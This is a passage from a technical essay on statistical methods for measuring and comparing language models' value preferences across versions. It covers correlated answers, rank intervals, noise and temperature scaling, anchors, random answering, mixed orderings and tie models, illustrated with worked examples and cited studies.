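All these figures assume that the choices are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose the 400 choices come from 20 dilemmas, each answered 20 times. Whatever makes honesty attractive in the dying dog dilemma is present in every repetition and rewording of it, so the twentieth answer about the dog adds much less information about honesty in general than the first answer to a different dilemma.

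Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, the factor by which correlation between answers increases the variance of an estimate. With $m$ answers per dilemma and a correlation of $r$ between any two of them, the design effect is $1+(m-1)r$. For 20 answers per dilemma and a correlation of 0.2, it is 4.8, so the 400 choices give about as much information as 83 independent ones. The standard error of version C's margin rises from 0.10 to 0.22.

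Kaplan's method shows how to deal with this. He wrote questions about a model's dispositions, such as whether it accepts being shut down, and gave each one six wordings. He treats each question, rather than each wording, as an independent unit. To get a confidence interval, he resamples the questions with replacement 10,000 times, keeping all the wordings of each question together, and recalculates the result each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. A researcher can do the same with dilemmas and refit all the utilities each time, which also accounts for the covariance.

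Kaplan pairs the two versions' answers to the same dilemmas because a dilemma that favours honesty favours it in both versions, so its effect largely cancels when the researcher subtracts one margin from the other. With the inflated errors, the fall from A to C would be about 2.2 standard errors from zero if each version had its own dilemmas. Pairing would reduce the standard error of that fall. It would not reduce the uncertainty about whether honesty still leads in version C, because that claim concerns only one version.

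Repeating the same dilemmas more times doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes the estimates more precise only for those dilemmas. Adding new dilemmas usually helps more.

### Testing an unchanged model against itself

A null test checks whether the stated errors are realistic. The researcher takes two separate samples of answers from the same model version, analyses them as if they came from different versions, and looks for differences. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. A much larger share means the stated errors are too small or something other than the model differs between the samples.

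Kaplan ran this test on 40 configurations, mostly fine-tuned copies of two small open models under various settings. He measured the share of acceptable answers instead of margins, but the logic is the same. On questions about whether a model would decline extra resources or power, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, matching the expected 5%. The interval excluded zero in one case for questions about accepting human oversight and in none for harmful requests.

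Passing a null test doesn't show that the dilemmas are representative, because both samples contain the same ones. The test can also miss disturbances that affect both samples equally. When Kaplan ran an unmodified model on different server instances, its results varied by up to about 3 percentage points. Near an even split, that is 0.12 in log-odds, more than honesty's lead in version C. If two versions will be tested months apart, the two samples for the null test should also come from different days and machines. If a provider hosts the model, however, the provider may change it between samples.

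When Kaplan finds no change, he also reports how large a change he could have missed. His equivalence bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. If two versions with 400 independent choices each both showed a margin of exactly 0.8, the bound would be about ±0.25, so a fall to 0.55 would still be possible. The bound for honesty's margin in version C is ±0.26, so the data are consistent with a tie but don't establish one.

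### Ranks under near-ties

Some researchers estimate the uncertainty of the ranks instead of the margins. They can use the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, ranks the values each time and reports the range that contains 95% of the ranks. Xie, Singh and Zhang (2009), in *Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks*, showed that these intervals may not contain the true rank as often as they should when items are tied or nearly tied. They proposed a modified bootstrap and illustrated it on 79 hospitals and other facilities of the US Veterans Health Administration. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) restates the result, calling the simple bootstrap's rankings overconfident.

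Bootstrap intervals for ranks can be misleading because a rank jumps when two utilities cross. Suppose ten values are exactly tied, but one finishes well ahead in the sample by luck. The resampled data come from that same sample, so the value stays near the top in most resamples, and the bootstrap interval for its rank might run from 1 to 3. Another sample would have put a different value near the top.

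Mogstad and colleagues avoid the jump by working with differences first. They calculate confidence intervals for the differences between items, with a 95% probability that all the intervals are correct at once. For each item, they count how many others are clearly above it and how many clearly below. If $a$ items are clearly above and $b$ clearly below in a list of $k$, the rank lies between $a+1$ and $k-b$. The R package *csranks* (2024) implements this method. *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) derives ranks from differences in the same way for utilities fitted to choices.

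Suppose that in version C the estimates match the true margins and each pair has 400 choices. A simple correction for comparing ten pairs requires a margin of about 2.8 standard errors. Every pair meets this threshold except honesty and harm prevention, so those two each get the rank interval 1–2, and privacy, autonomy and creativity get ranks 3, 4 and 5. With 50 choices per pair, privacy is no longer clearly below honesty or harm prevention, and all three get the interval 1–3.

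The guarantee behind the original method holds only for large samples. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) gives a version that holds for any sample size when each respondent picks one option, such as a political party, from a list. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) uses simulation to construct sets with a similar guarantee for a broader range of models.

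Confidence intervals cover only sampling error. Huang and colleagues tested a different weakness by asking how few votes they could delete to change a leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, deleting 2 of 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview past GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. The team searched for influential votes with a fast approximation, then confirmed the reversal by refitting the model exactly. Deleting votes also had a surprisingly large effect on the rankings that LMArena, the company behind the site, based on bootstrap intervals. MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much less sensitive, and changing its leaderboard required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes.

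Both of the deleted votes were upsets, in which GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. In a Bradley–Terry fit, each result pulls on the scores in proportion to its difference from the predicted probability. If the predicted probability of a win is 99%, a win has a pull of 0.01 and a loss has a pull of 0.99. A test of values is vulnerable to upsets in the same way. If honesty and harm prevention are nearly tied, a few misread answers in which the model seems to choose creativity over honesty could decide which of the two ranks higher.

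Two votes among so many can hardly have changed the margin between the two GPT-4 models, but they changed the order because the margin was already close to zero. Huang and colleagues found more generally that smaller gaps were easier to reverse.

### One answer per order on the AI Values Dashboard

The AI Values Dashboard, by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), applies these methods to current models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It compares people, companies and countries instead of abstract values. The models answer questions such as "Who do you care about more?" and choose which of two countries they trust more to be a force for good. A Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into Elo scores with confidence intervals.

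The Center for AI Safety asks about every pair in both orders, but only once per order for each question. A margin calculated directly from the two answers is therefore zero if they split and infinite if they agree. Two answers also reveal little about a single pair. In the dilemma about the dog, honesty has an 82% chance of being chosen in one position and a 56% chance in the other, so it would win both answers 46% of the time, the answers would split 46% of the time, and harm prevention would win both the remaining 8%.

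Each score is instead estimated from comparisons with many opponents. In a hypothetical list of 100 people, each person would appear in 198 answers to a given question. Even in the best case, with independent answers and evenly matched pairs, the margin between two people would have a standard error of about 0.2, or 35 Elo points, so a 50-point lead could easily arise by chance.

For estimating a ranking, comparing each pair only twice is a sensible use of a limited number of queries, for the same reason that new dilemmas are more informative than repetitions of old ones. It is less suitable for tracking one margin over time. A model that favours one side of a pair 70% of the time can produce the same 2–0 result as a model that always favours it, so an update that changed the model's rate from one to the other could easily leave the result unchanged.

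The fit drops refusals, but the files on individual pairs record a tie both when the model refuses and when its choice flips with the order of the options, so a tie there need not mean that the model is indifferent. The files also list the winner in each order and the model's brief reason. Anyone can use them to refit the scores with a position term, calculate the covariances that separate error bars omit, or delete a few upsets to see whether the leader changes.

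## Comparing margins between versions when the utility scale can change

A model's choices reveal how far apart two utilities are only in relation to the randomness of the choosing. The fitting models described above share the form

$$P(1 \succ 2) = F\left(\frac{u_1-u_2}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $F$ is a logistic or normal curve and $\lambda$ is the size of the random element, or noise. In version A of the five-value example, honesty has a utility of 2.0 and harm prevention 1.2. With a logistic curve and $\lambda = 1$, the fraction is 0.8 and the model picks honesty 69% of the time. Halving both utilities turns the fraction into 0.4/1, and doubling $\lambda$ turns it into 0.8/2. Either way it equals 0.4, and honesty wins 60% of the time. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a program that fits choice models, gives the general rule that multiplying the utilities and the noise by the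 same number leaves the choices as they were.

Fitting software must fix $\lambda$ at some value, and a Bradley–Terry fit sets it to 1, so any change in the noise looks like a change in the utilities. If version B's margins are half of version A's, the update may have brought the utilities closer together or doubled the noise, and collecting more choices between the same values cannot show which. B's margins still correctly describe how often each value wins, but they don't show whether a unit of utility means the same thing in both versions.

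When comparing versions, the sign of a margin is more reliable than its size. Because $\lambda$ is positive, more noise can shrink honesty's lead towards zero but can't put harm prevention ahead.

### Temperature and sharper answers

The easiest way to change the noise is to change the sampling temperature. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the sampling program divides the logits by the temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities. If the answer is a single letter,

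$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{z_A-z_B}{T}$$

where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the logits of the two letters. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this is equivalent to adding random noise to each logit, with $T$ as the size of the noise, and picking the highest total. A logit gap of 0.8 gives a choice probability of 83% at a temperature of 0.5, 69% at 1 and 60% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the higher logit every time, however small the gap.

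Doubling the temperature would therefore turn version A into version B exactly if each pair of values had only one question. This no longer holds when results from different dilemmas are pooled. Suppose the logit gap favours honesty by 4 in one dilemma and harm prevention by 1 in each of two others. At a temperature of 1, the model picks honesty in 51% of answers overall. At 0.5 the figure falls to 41%, because the model now rarely picks honesty in the two dilemmas where it was slightly behind, and at 2 it rises to 55%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 thus reverses the order of the two values, although the model is the same. Researchers should therefore test both versions at the same temperature. Correcting for a temperature difference is harder when a model writes out its reasoning first, since the temperature then affects every word of the reasoning and not just the final letter.

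Researchers can read an open-weight model's logits directly, which avoids the effect of temperature. They often can't do this for a model behind a provider's interface, and Buchanan and Foster point out that an unknown temperature can't be separated from the scale of the logits.

Training can change that scale too. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. They assumed that a portfolio's utility is $V = \mu - \beta R$, where $\mu$ is the expected return in per cent, $\beta$ is the model's risk aversion, and $R$ is the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation. The logit gap between two portfolios is then $\kappa(V_A - V_B)$, where the scale $\kappa$ is the number of logits per unit of utility. Across the models, risk aversion varied by a factor of nearly four, while $\kappa$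 varied almost fortyfold, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B.

The two economists then fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to be almost neutral towards risk and to differ only in scale. The targets for $\kappa$ were 1, 2 and 4, and the measured values were 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. If two portfolios have the same $R$ and one offers an extra percentage point of return, the original model would pick that one 51% of the time, and the three copies would pick it 73%, 88% and 98% of the time. Raising $\kappa$ affects choices as lowering the temperature would, but the change is in the model's weights.

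Even this deliberate change of scale had side effects. When the team added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, the odds between the original two shifted much more in the sharpest copy than in the first, and the larger scale could not fully explain the difference. Training another copy to be moderately cautious changed both its $\kappa$, to 0.72, and its risk aversion, to half that of the original model.

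The position term, which measures the preference for the first option, helps to identify a temperature change. In the dilemma about the dog, the margin was 0.88 and the position term was 0.64. Doubling the temperature would halve both. If an update halves the margins but leaves the position term at 0.64, a temperature change does not explain the update's effect. In Buchanan and Foster's results, when Llama 3.1 8B explained its reasoning before choosing, its $\kappa$ rose almost fivefold, but its position term rose fifteenfold, from 0.17 to 2.63.

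### Noise that belongs to one value or one pair

A Thurstonian fit gives each option its own variance, so margins can shrink while the means stay the same. A researcher who compared only the two versions' means would then see no change.

If only honesty's variance grows, its margins shrink roughly in proportion, while margins between other values stay the same. Its lead over harm prevention might fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and its lead over creativity from 5.0 to 2.5. A fall in honesty's mean would subtract the same amount from each lead, leaving, for example, 0.4 over harm prevention and 4.6 over creativity. Wide margins therefore distinguish the two cases most clearly, although they are also the hardest to measure precisely.

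Noise can also depend on which two options are compared. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives the example of job offers that differ in salary, location and work-life balance. People may choose inconsistently between them because the comparison is hard, even if one offer is much better. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) studies models in which every pair has its own noise. Without some limit on how the noise varies between pairs, these models imply only that the preferred option is chosen more than half the time. If honesty's lead over harm prevention narrows and nothing else changes, the two utilities may have moved closer together, or the dilemmas that involve both may have become harder for the model to resolve.

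### The problem in sociology

Sociologists met the same difficulty when comparing men with women. In *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, Allison (1999) analysed the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. In separate logistic regressions, each extra article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men but only 4% for women. This gap could reflect discrimination or a difference in scale, because a logistic regression estimates each effect divided by the size of the unexplained variation, just as a Bradley–Terry fit estimates utilities divided by the noise. If unmeasured circumstances mattered more in women's careers, all the women's coefficients would be understated relative to the men's.

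They were in fact all smaller, at 25% to 86% of the men's. Allison fitted a model in which every factor had the same effect on both sexes and only the unexplained variation differed, and estimated that this variation was 26% lower for men than for women. Letting all the effects differ as well did not improve the fit significantly (p = 0.13), so the data gave no firm evidence that women got less credit for their articles.

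Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, extended the warning to comparisons across samples and points in time, which would include two versions of a model. Buis (2015), in *Logistic regression*, replied that researchers can often make such comparisons, and Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, argued that most researchers need not worry about the problem. Kuha and Mills compare it to measuring one group in inches and the other in centimetres, and say it arises only for researchers interested in the hidden quantity behind the observed outcome.

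### Ratios and anchors

If noise divides all of a version's margins by the same number, that number cancels out of their ratios. Allison suggests looking at the ratios of the coefficients as a first check. From version A to version B, all four margins between neighbouring values halve. From A to C, honesty's margin over harm prevention falls to an eighth of its size while the other three stay the same, which no common change of scale could produce.

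Ratios of small margins are imprecise, though. With 400 direct choices per pair in each version, the ratio of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.14 for honesty and harm prevention, but 0.06 for autonomy and creativity.

Buchanan and Foster's $\beta$ is also a ratio, between the weight a model gives to risk and the weight it gives to return. When they used random portfolio pairs instead of carefully chosen ones, $\kappa$ rose in all seven open-weight models, by 7% to 47%, while $\beta$ changed by at most about 12%. Ratios correct for the scale, but they can still change with the wording. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact format, Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002.

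An exchange rate, such as the number of lives in one region that a model treats as equal to one life in another, also does not change when all utilities are rescaled together. Two options with equal utility remain equal if every utility is halved. Trhlik and colleagues found that these rates changed by a median factor of 2.47 when a model answered in different settings. A change in randomness alone could not have shifted the rates that much.

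The other remedy is to use an anchor, something the researcher assumes is the same in both versions. In transport research the anchor is often money. EPFL's *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, a worked example for choice-modelling software, fixes the weight of cost at −1, so that utilities are in Swiss francs and the software estimates the scale. Economists such as Swait and Louviere go further and assume that all preferences are equal across groups, so that only the noise can differ.

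In a test of values, the anchors could be items that the update probably did not affect. The gap between autonomy and creativity stays at 2.2 from A to C, so a researcher who used those two as anchors would conclude that the scale has not changed and honesty has lost 0.7. If the researcher used honesty and creativity instead, the scale would appear to have shrunk to 0.86 of its original size, because the gap between them falls from 5.0 to 4.3. Dividing the margins in C by 0.86 then leaves honesty unchanged, while harm prevention gains 0.68, privacy 0.59 and autonomy 0.36.

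Both accounts reproduce the choices equally well. Kuha and Mills make the same criticism of Allison's method, that different assumptions can fit the data identically but give very different estimates. The reason for trusting an anchor has to come from outside the data, such as from knowledge of what the developer trained on. Choosing the anchors before seeing the results also helps, as does using several pairs whose margins are neither tiny nor so large that the choice is nearly certain.

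### Slope and residuals

Regression uses all the values at once. The researcher plots each value's new utility $u_i'$ against its old utility $u_i$ and fits a straight line:

$$u_i' = a + b\,u_i + e_i, \qquad b = \frac{\sum (u_i-\bar u)(u_i'-\bar u')}{\sum (u_i-\bar u)^2}$$

The slope $b$ estimates the common scale change. The intercept $a$ has no meaning, because the zero of each version's utilities is arbitrary. The residual $e_i$, a value's distance above or below the line, estimates how much that value moved apart from the common scale change.

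From A to B, the slope is 0.5 and all the residuals are zero. From A to C, the slope is 0.91 and the intercept is −0.14.

| Value | Utility in A | Utility in C | Predicted by the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.68 | −0.38 |
| Harm prevention | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Privacy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Autonomy | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.87 | 0.07 |
| Creativity | −3.0 | −3.0 | −2.87 | −0.13 |

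Honesty has the largest residual, so the method identifies the right value, but it gets the amounts wrong. Honesty fell by 0.7 and nothing else moved, but the regression gives a general shrinkage of 9%, a fall of 0.38 for honesty and small changes in the other values. Least squares minimizes the sum of the squared residuals, so it penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. It therefore tilts and lowers the line towards honesty, away from the other four values.

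Values at the ends of the scale affect the fitted line most. If creativity, rather than honesty, had fallen by 0.7, the slope would be 1.14 and creativity's residual would be only −0.15. The largest residual would be 0.25, for autonomy, even though its utility had not changed.

A simple safeguard is to refit the line with one value left out at a time. When honesty is left out, the other four values in version C lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1, and honesty is 0.7 below it. Another safeguard is to take the median of the ratios of all ten margins, known as the Theil–Sen slope. Four of the ratios involve honesty and range from 0.125 to 0.86, and the other six are exactly 1, so the median is 1. Both methods assume that most values stayed where they were, which is usually reasonable for a small update but less so for a new generation of model.

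Errors in the old utilities create a different problem by flattening the line. Suppose the true utilities of a set of values have a standard deviation of 0.3, and each estimate has an independent error of 0.15. Two samples from the same unchanged model would then give an average slope of about 0.8, as if the utility scale had shrunk by a fifth. The bias would be tiny for the widely spread values in version A. The researcher can measure it with the null test described earlier, which compares a version with itself. The researcher can also swap the axes and regress the old utilities on the new ones. The slope will be above 1 if the scale really shrank, but below 1 if the apparent shrinkage comes only from the errors.

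### Whether a common shrinkage is a change of values

Even with a perfect estimate of the slope, people can disagree about whether version B's values have changed. One view is that they are the same as version A's, because all the margins are in the same proportions and every exchange rate is unchanged. This view is strongest when temperature caused the change, since few people would say that a model has new priorities because someone changed a sampling setting. Economists often describe people in the same way. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes a consumer whose preferences are all scaled down together as simply someone who chooses more randomly.

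Allison's test assumes this, because it attributes any uniform difference to noise. If the true effects for women were all 40% smaller than for men, the test would probably find no difference, however large the sample. Allison calls this a possible flaw and says there is no way around it. A slope of 0.5 with no residuals is therefore poor evidence that a model's values have stayed the same, since a uniform weakening of its values would produce the same result.

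The opposing view is that a model's values are whatever it tends to do. In 1,000 conflicts between honesty and harm prevention, version A acts against its higher-ranked value about 310 times and version B about 400 times. If a preference is a disposition to choose, as Wang and colleagues define it, then version B's weaker disposition is a different preference. Kuha and Mills's argument supports this view, since someone who cares about the choices themselves can compare them directly, without correcting for scale.

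Kuha and Mills also quote the statistician Joseph Berkson, who in 1951 criticized colleagues for calculating how much animals vary in their "tolerance" of a poison from death rates alone. He warned that they might be putting a number on something that doesn't exist. The same objection could apply to a utility that stays constant while the model's choices move closer to an even split.

Sung and Wincelberg give an example in which the two views rank people differently. According to a standard economic model fitted to their choices, Anne is more risk-averse than Bob and her choices are less noisy. Offered a certain $10 or an even chance of $4 or $16, Anne takes the safe option 65% of the time and Bob 62%. When all the amounts are tripled, the same model predicts 69% for Anne and 74% for Bob. Anne's fitted preferences are still the more cautious, but Bob is now predicted to take the safe option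 more often. Sung and Wincelberg regard such predictions as a defect of the usual utility functions, which is a further reason not to treat a fitted utility as conclusive evidence of what someone values.

Researchers can sometimes find out where a language model's extra randomness comes from. If the logits are the same and only the temperature rose, the first view seems right, because the change is outside the model. If the temperature stayed at 1 and the logit gaps halved, the second view is more convincing. The sampling program adds the same noise as before, so calling the model noisier just means that its preferences have become weaker. For a closed model, researchers usually can't tell which of the two happened, so it is safest to report both the slope and the choice probabilities.

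Neither view implies that a model whose choices are more random understands its options less well. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the randomness of choices, confidence in them and understanding of the problem are in general unrelated, so a chooser can become more consistent and more confident while making worse decisions.

### Reading the three measures together

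The slope is a good estimate of the scale only when the residuals are small. Suppose version E has the same five utilities as version A but assigns them differently, with privacy at 2.0, autonomy at 1.2, harm prevention at 0.6, honesty at −0.8 and creativity still at −3.0. The model is as decisive as before, but the slope is 0.54, close to the 0.5 of version B. The slope equals Pearson's correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two versions' standard deviations, so it can fall when the values change order as well as when the scale shrinks. Here the residuals are large, running from −1.88 to 1.68, which shows that the values have changed order.

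| Pattern | Example | Spearman's rho | Slope | Residuals | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common shrinkage | A to B | 1 | 0.5 | All zero | Same relative priorities, but every choice is closer to an even split |
| Common growth | B to A | 1 | 2 | All zero | Same relative priorities, but every choice is more consistent |
| One narrowing gap | A to C | 1 | 0.91 | Largest −0.38 (honesty) | One value has probably moved; refit without it to estimate how far |
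| Swap of near-ties | C to D | 0.9 | 0.98 | Largest −0.13 (honesty) | The order changed, but the choices hardly did |
| Broad reordering | A to E | 0.1 | 0.54 | −1.88 to 1.68 | Several priorities changed, and the slope does not measure the scale |

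## Indifference, random answers and mixed orderings behind a small margin

In version C of the five-value example, the model picks honesty over harm prevention 52% of the time because honesty's utility has fallen almost to the level of harm prevention's, leaving the model close to indifferent between the two. But a researcher who sees only the 52% can't rule out other explanations. The model could be answering some questions at random, or favouring honesty strongly in some answers and harm prevention just as strongly in others. It could also find the two values hard to compare, as people do when choosing between very different goods.

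These possibilities affect users differently. For example, a slightly stronger reason to tell the truth should sway an indifferent model but would not affect one that is answering at random.

### Random answers

Language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, and some state that they are picking at random. Chawla and colleagues allow for this with a formula that Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, devised for contests between people or animals:

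$$p = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

Here θ is a value's utility and σ is the logistic curve. The model chooses between the two options at random, with equal probability, on a fraction α of questions on average, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry rule. If version A started choosing at random on 30% of questions, its margins would change as follows.

| Pair | Margin without the coin | Margin with α = 0.3 | Share remaining |
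|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevention over privacy | 0.6 | 0.41 | 69% |
| Honesty over harm prevention | 0.8 | 0.55 | 68% |
| Privacy over autonomy | 1.4 | 0.90 | 64% |
| Autonomy over creativity | 2.2 | 1.27 | 58% |
| Honesty over creativity | 5.0 | 1.70 | 34% |

Coin-toss answers shrink wide margins the most because they cap every choice probability. A value that the model would otherwise always choose still loses half of the coin tosses, so it wins at most 85% of the time, which limits its margin to 1.73.

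A common scale change would instead shrink all five margins by the same proportion. If it cut honesty's lead over harm prevention from 0.8 to 0.55, honesty would still beat creativity 97% of the time, compared with 85% under random answering. Random answering also stops the margins from adding up. The four margins between neighbouring values then total 3.13, but the direct margin between honesty and creativity is only 1.70. Researchers need direct comparisons between values at opposite ends of the order to see either sign of random answering, and efficient ranking methods tend to skip those comparisons.

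Jerdee and Newman combined both effects in one formula by multiplying the difference in utilities by a scale factor. In most of the sports and games they studied, they found little sign of luck beyond the upsets that small differences in skill would produce. In social hierarchies the differences in rank were much larger, but even a clear underdog often had some chance of winning.

Random answering can't reverse the order of two values, since honesty stays ahead as long as α, the share of answers chosen at random, is below 1. It is also easy to detect when it affects all questions equally. Lowering honesty's share against harm prevention from 69% to 52% would require an α of almost 0.9, and honesty would then beat even creativity only 56% of the time. Random answering is harder to detect if it occurs only in dilemmas about painful truths.

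### Two orderings in one model

Suppose a model sometimes puts honesty first, choosing it over harm prevention 95% of the time, and sometimes puts harm prevention first, choosing honesty only 5% of the time. If the honesty-first ordering governs 60% of its answers, the overall choice probability is

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.59$$

The corresponding margin of 0.36 looks like a mild preference for honesty, but each time the model answers, it has a strong preference for either honesty or harm prevention, with a margin of 2.94. If an update lowers the weight of the honesty-first ordering from 60% to 45%, honesty's share falls to 45.5% and harm prevention takes the lead. The overall order flips when that weight falls below 50%, even though neither ordering has changed.

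A mixture of orderings is easy to spot when the ordering depends on the dilemma. For example, honesty might win about 95% of the time in 60 dilemmas out of 100 and about 5% of the time in the other 40, and listing the results by dilemma would show the split. But if the model picks an ordering afresh for each answer, with the same 60/40 odds, honesty wins near 59% of the time in every dilemma, and we can't distinguish this from a mild preference however many times we repeat the dilemmas.

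The evidence then has to come from other pairs. Suppose the honesty-first ordering is honesty, harm prevention, privacy, and the other is harm prevention, privacy, honesty. If the model follows whichever ordering it is using 95% of the time, it picks harm prevention over privacy in 95% of cases but honesty over privacy in only 59%. No Bradley–Terry model can reproduce this, because honesty beats harm prevention and so would have to do at least as well against privacy as harm prevention does. The general rule, called strong stochastic transitivity, is that if a model picks *i* over *j* and *j* over *k*, each at least half the time, it must pick *i* over *k* at least as often as it makes either of those choices.

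Chawla and colleagues tested this rule on seven open-weight models, using four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars. The researchers gave each model all 1,225 pairs in every task, in both orders and with four wordings.

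For each model and task, the team fitted the best account that used a single utility per item. They assumed only that an item's chance of winning never falls as its lead in average win rate grows, without requiring a logistic or normal curve. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from that account. In nearly every case, the real choices broke the rule by more than the simulated ones did. The excess persisted when the team analysed each wording and order separately, so a habit of picking the first option doesn't explain it. Its size varied widely. Measured as a shortfall in choice probability, the typical excess was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine but 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

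The team next fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, each with its own rate of random answers. They report an effective number of orderings, which is 1 when one ordering has all the weight and 1.96 when two split it 60–40. An asterisk marks fits in which the algorithm did not settle properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
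| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

One ordering was enough, or nearly enough, to describe the answers in 9 of the 28 cases. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering on the Moral Machine, sparing children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. Human answers to the same dilemmas split into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma's, and another, with 26%, favoured law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors.

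The mixture usually predicted the models' choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. But the number of orderings does not measure how many value systems a model has, because an extra ordering can reflect confusion about a fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, ranked Denver 3rd of the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. On simulated data, the method failed when random answers dominated. It recovered up to four orderings well but was less reliable with five, so the counts close to five are the least trustworthy.

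Breaking the transitivity rule doesn't prove that a model has several orderings, either. OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest excesses on half-lives, at 0.077, yet the mixture fit found only one ordering, so something else must have caused those violations. A model could also choose harm prevention over privacy 95% of the time and honesty over either of them 59% of the time if honesty's utility varied a lot from answer to answer, or if honesty were hard to compare with anything else. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used allows this pattern because it gives each option its own variance. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

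A cycle is stronger evidence of mixed orderings. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of consistent orderings can produce such a cycle, just as voters with consistent individual rankings can when they vote on each pair. Extra noise on one item or one pair can't, because it doesn't change which option the model chooses more often in each pair.

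### When models may answer "equal" or "it depends"

Forced choices hide neutrality, which can be addressed by offering neutral options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) offered them to 24 models, using the 16 values of LitmusValues. They asked each model which of two values should generally take priority, which gave a stated ranking. They also asked what to do in 3,000 dilemmas, which gave a revealed ranking. A model could choose either option, say that both were equal, or say that it depends. On the stated questions, the models gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

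When only the stated-preference questions offered neutral options, the two rankings agreed much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, Spearman's rho between them rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to the neutral options filtering out weak preferences, leaving strong ones that also showed up in the dilemmas. When the dilemmas offered neutral options too, rho fell to around zero or below for many models. Some Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, which left too few decisive choices for a ranking.

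The models stayed the same, and only the permitted answers differed. An update that just made a model more likely to answer "it depends" could therefore change its measured ranking without changing its choices when it has to pick one option.

Mahajan and colleagues left the neutral answers out of the rankings. Whether this distorts the margins depends on how neutral answers arise, and the two standard tie models differ on that. Both extend the Bradley–Terry model to three outcomes, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trace them to different assumptions. Rao and Kupper supposed in 1967 that judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold η. With a margin of *m*, the probabilities are

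$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(m-\eta), \qquad P(j \succ i) = \sigma(-m-\eta)$$

and the rest is the probability of a tie. Davidson's model of 1970 makes ties proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{m/2}}{e^{m/2}+e^{-m/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{m/2}+e^{-m/2}+\nu}$$

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) explain in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that this extension preserves Luce's choice axiom, so allowing ties does not change the odds of one item winning rather than the other.

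For honesty's margin of 0.8 over harm prevention, the two models give these results if equally matched values tie half the time.

| | Honesty | Neutral | Harm prevention | Margin without neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0.80 |
| Rao–Kupper | 43% | 44% | 13% | 1.18 |

Dropping neutral answers doesn't distort the margin under Davidson's model, but it makes the margin look almost 50% larger under Rao and Kupper's. A version with a higher threshold would then seem to have stronger priorities, even though it had only become more likely to give neutral answers.

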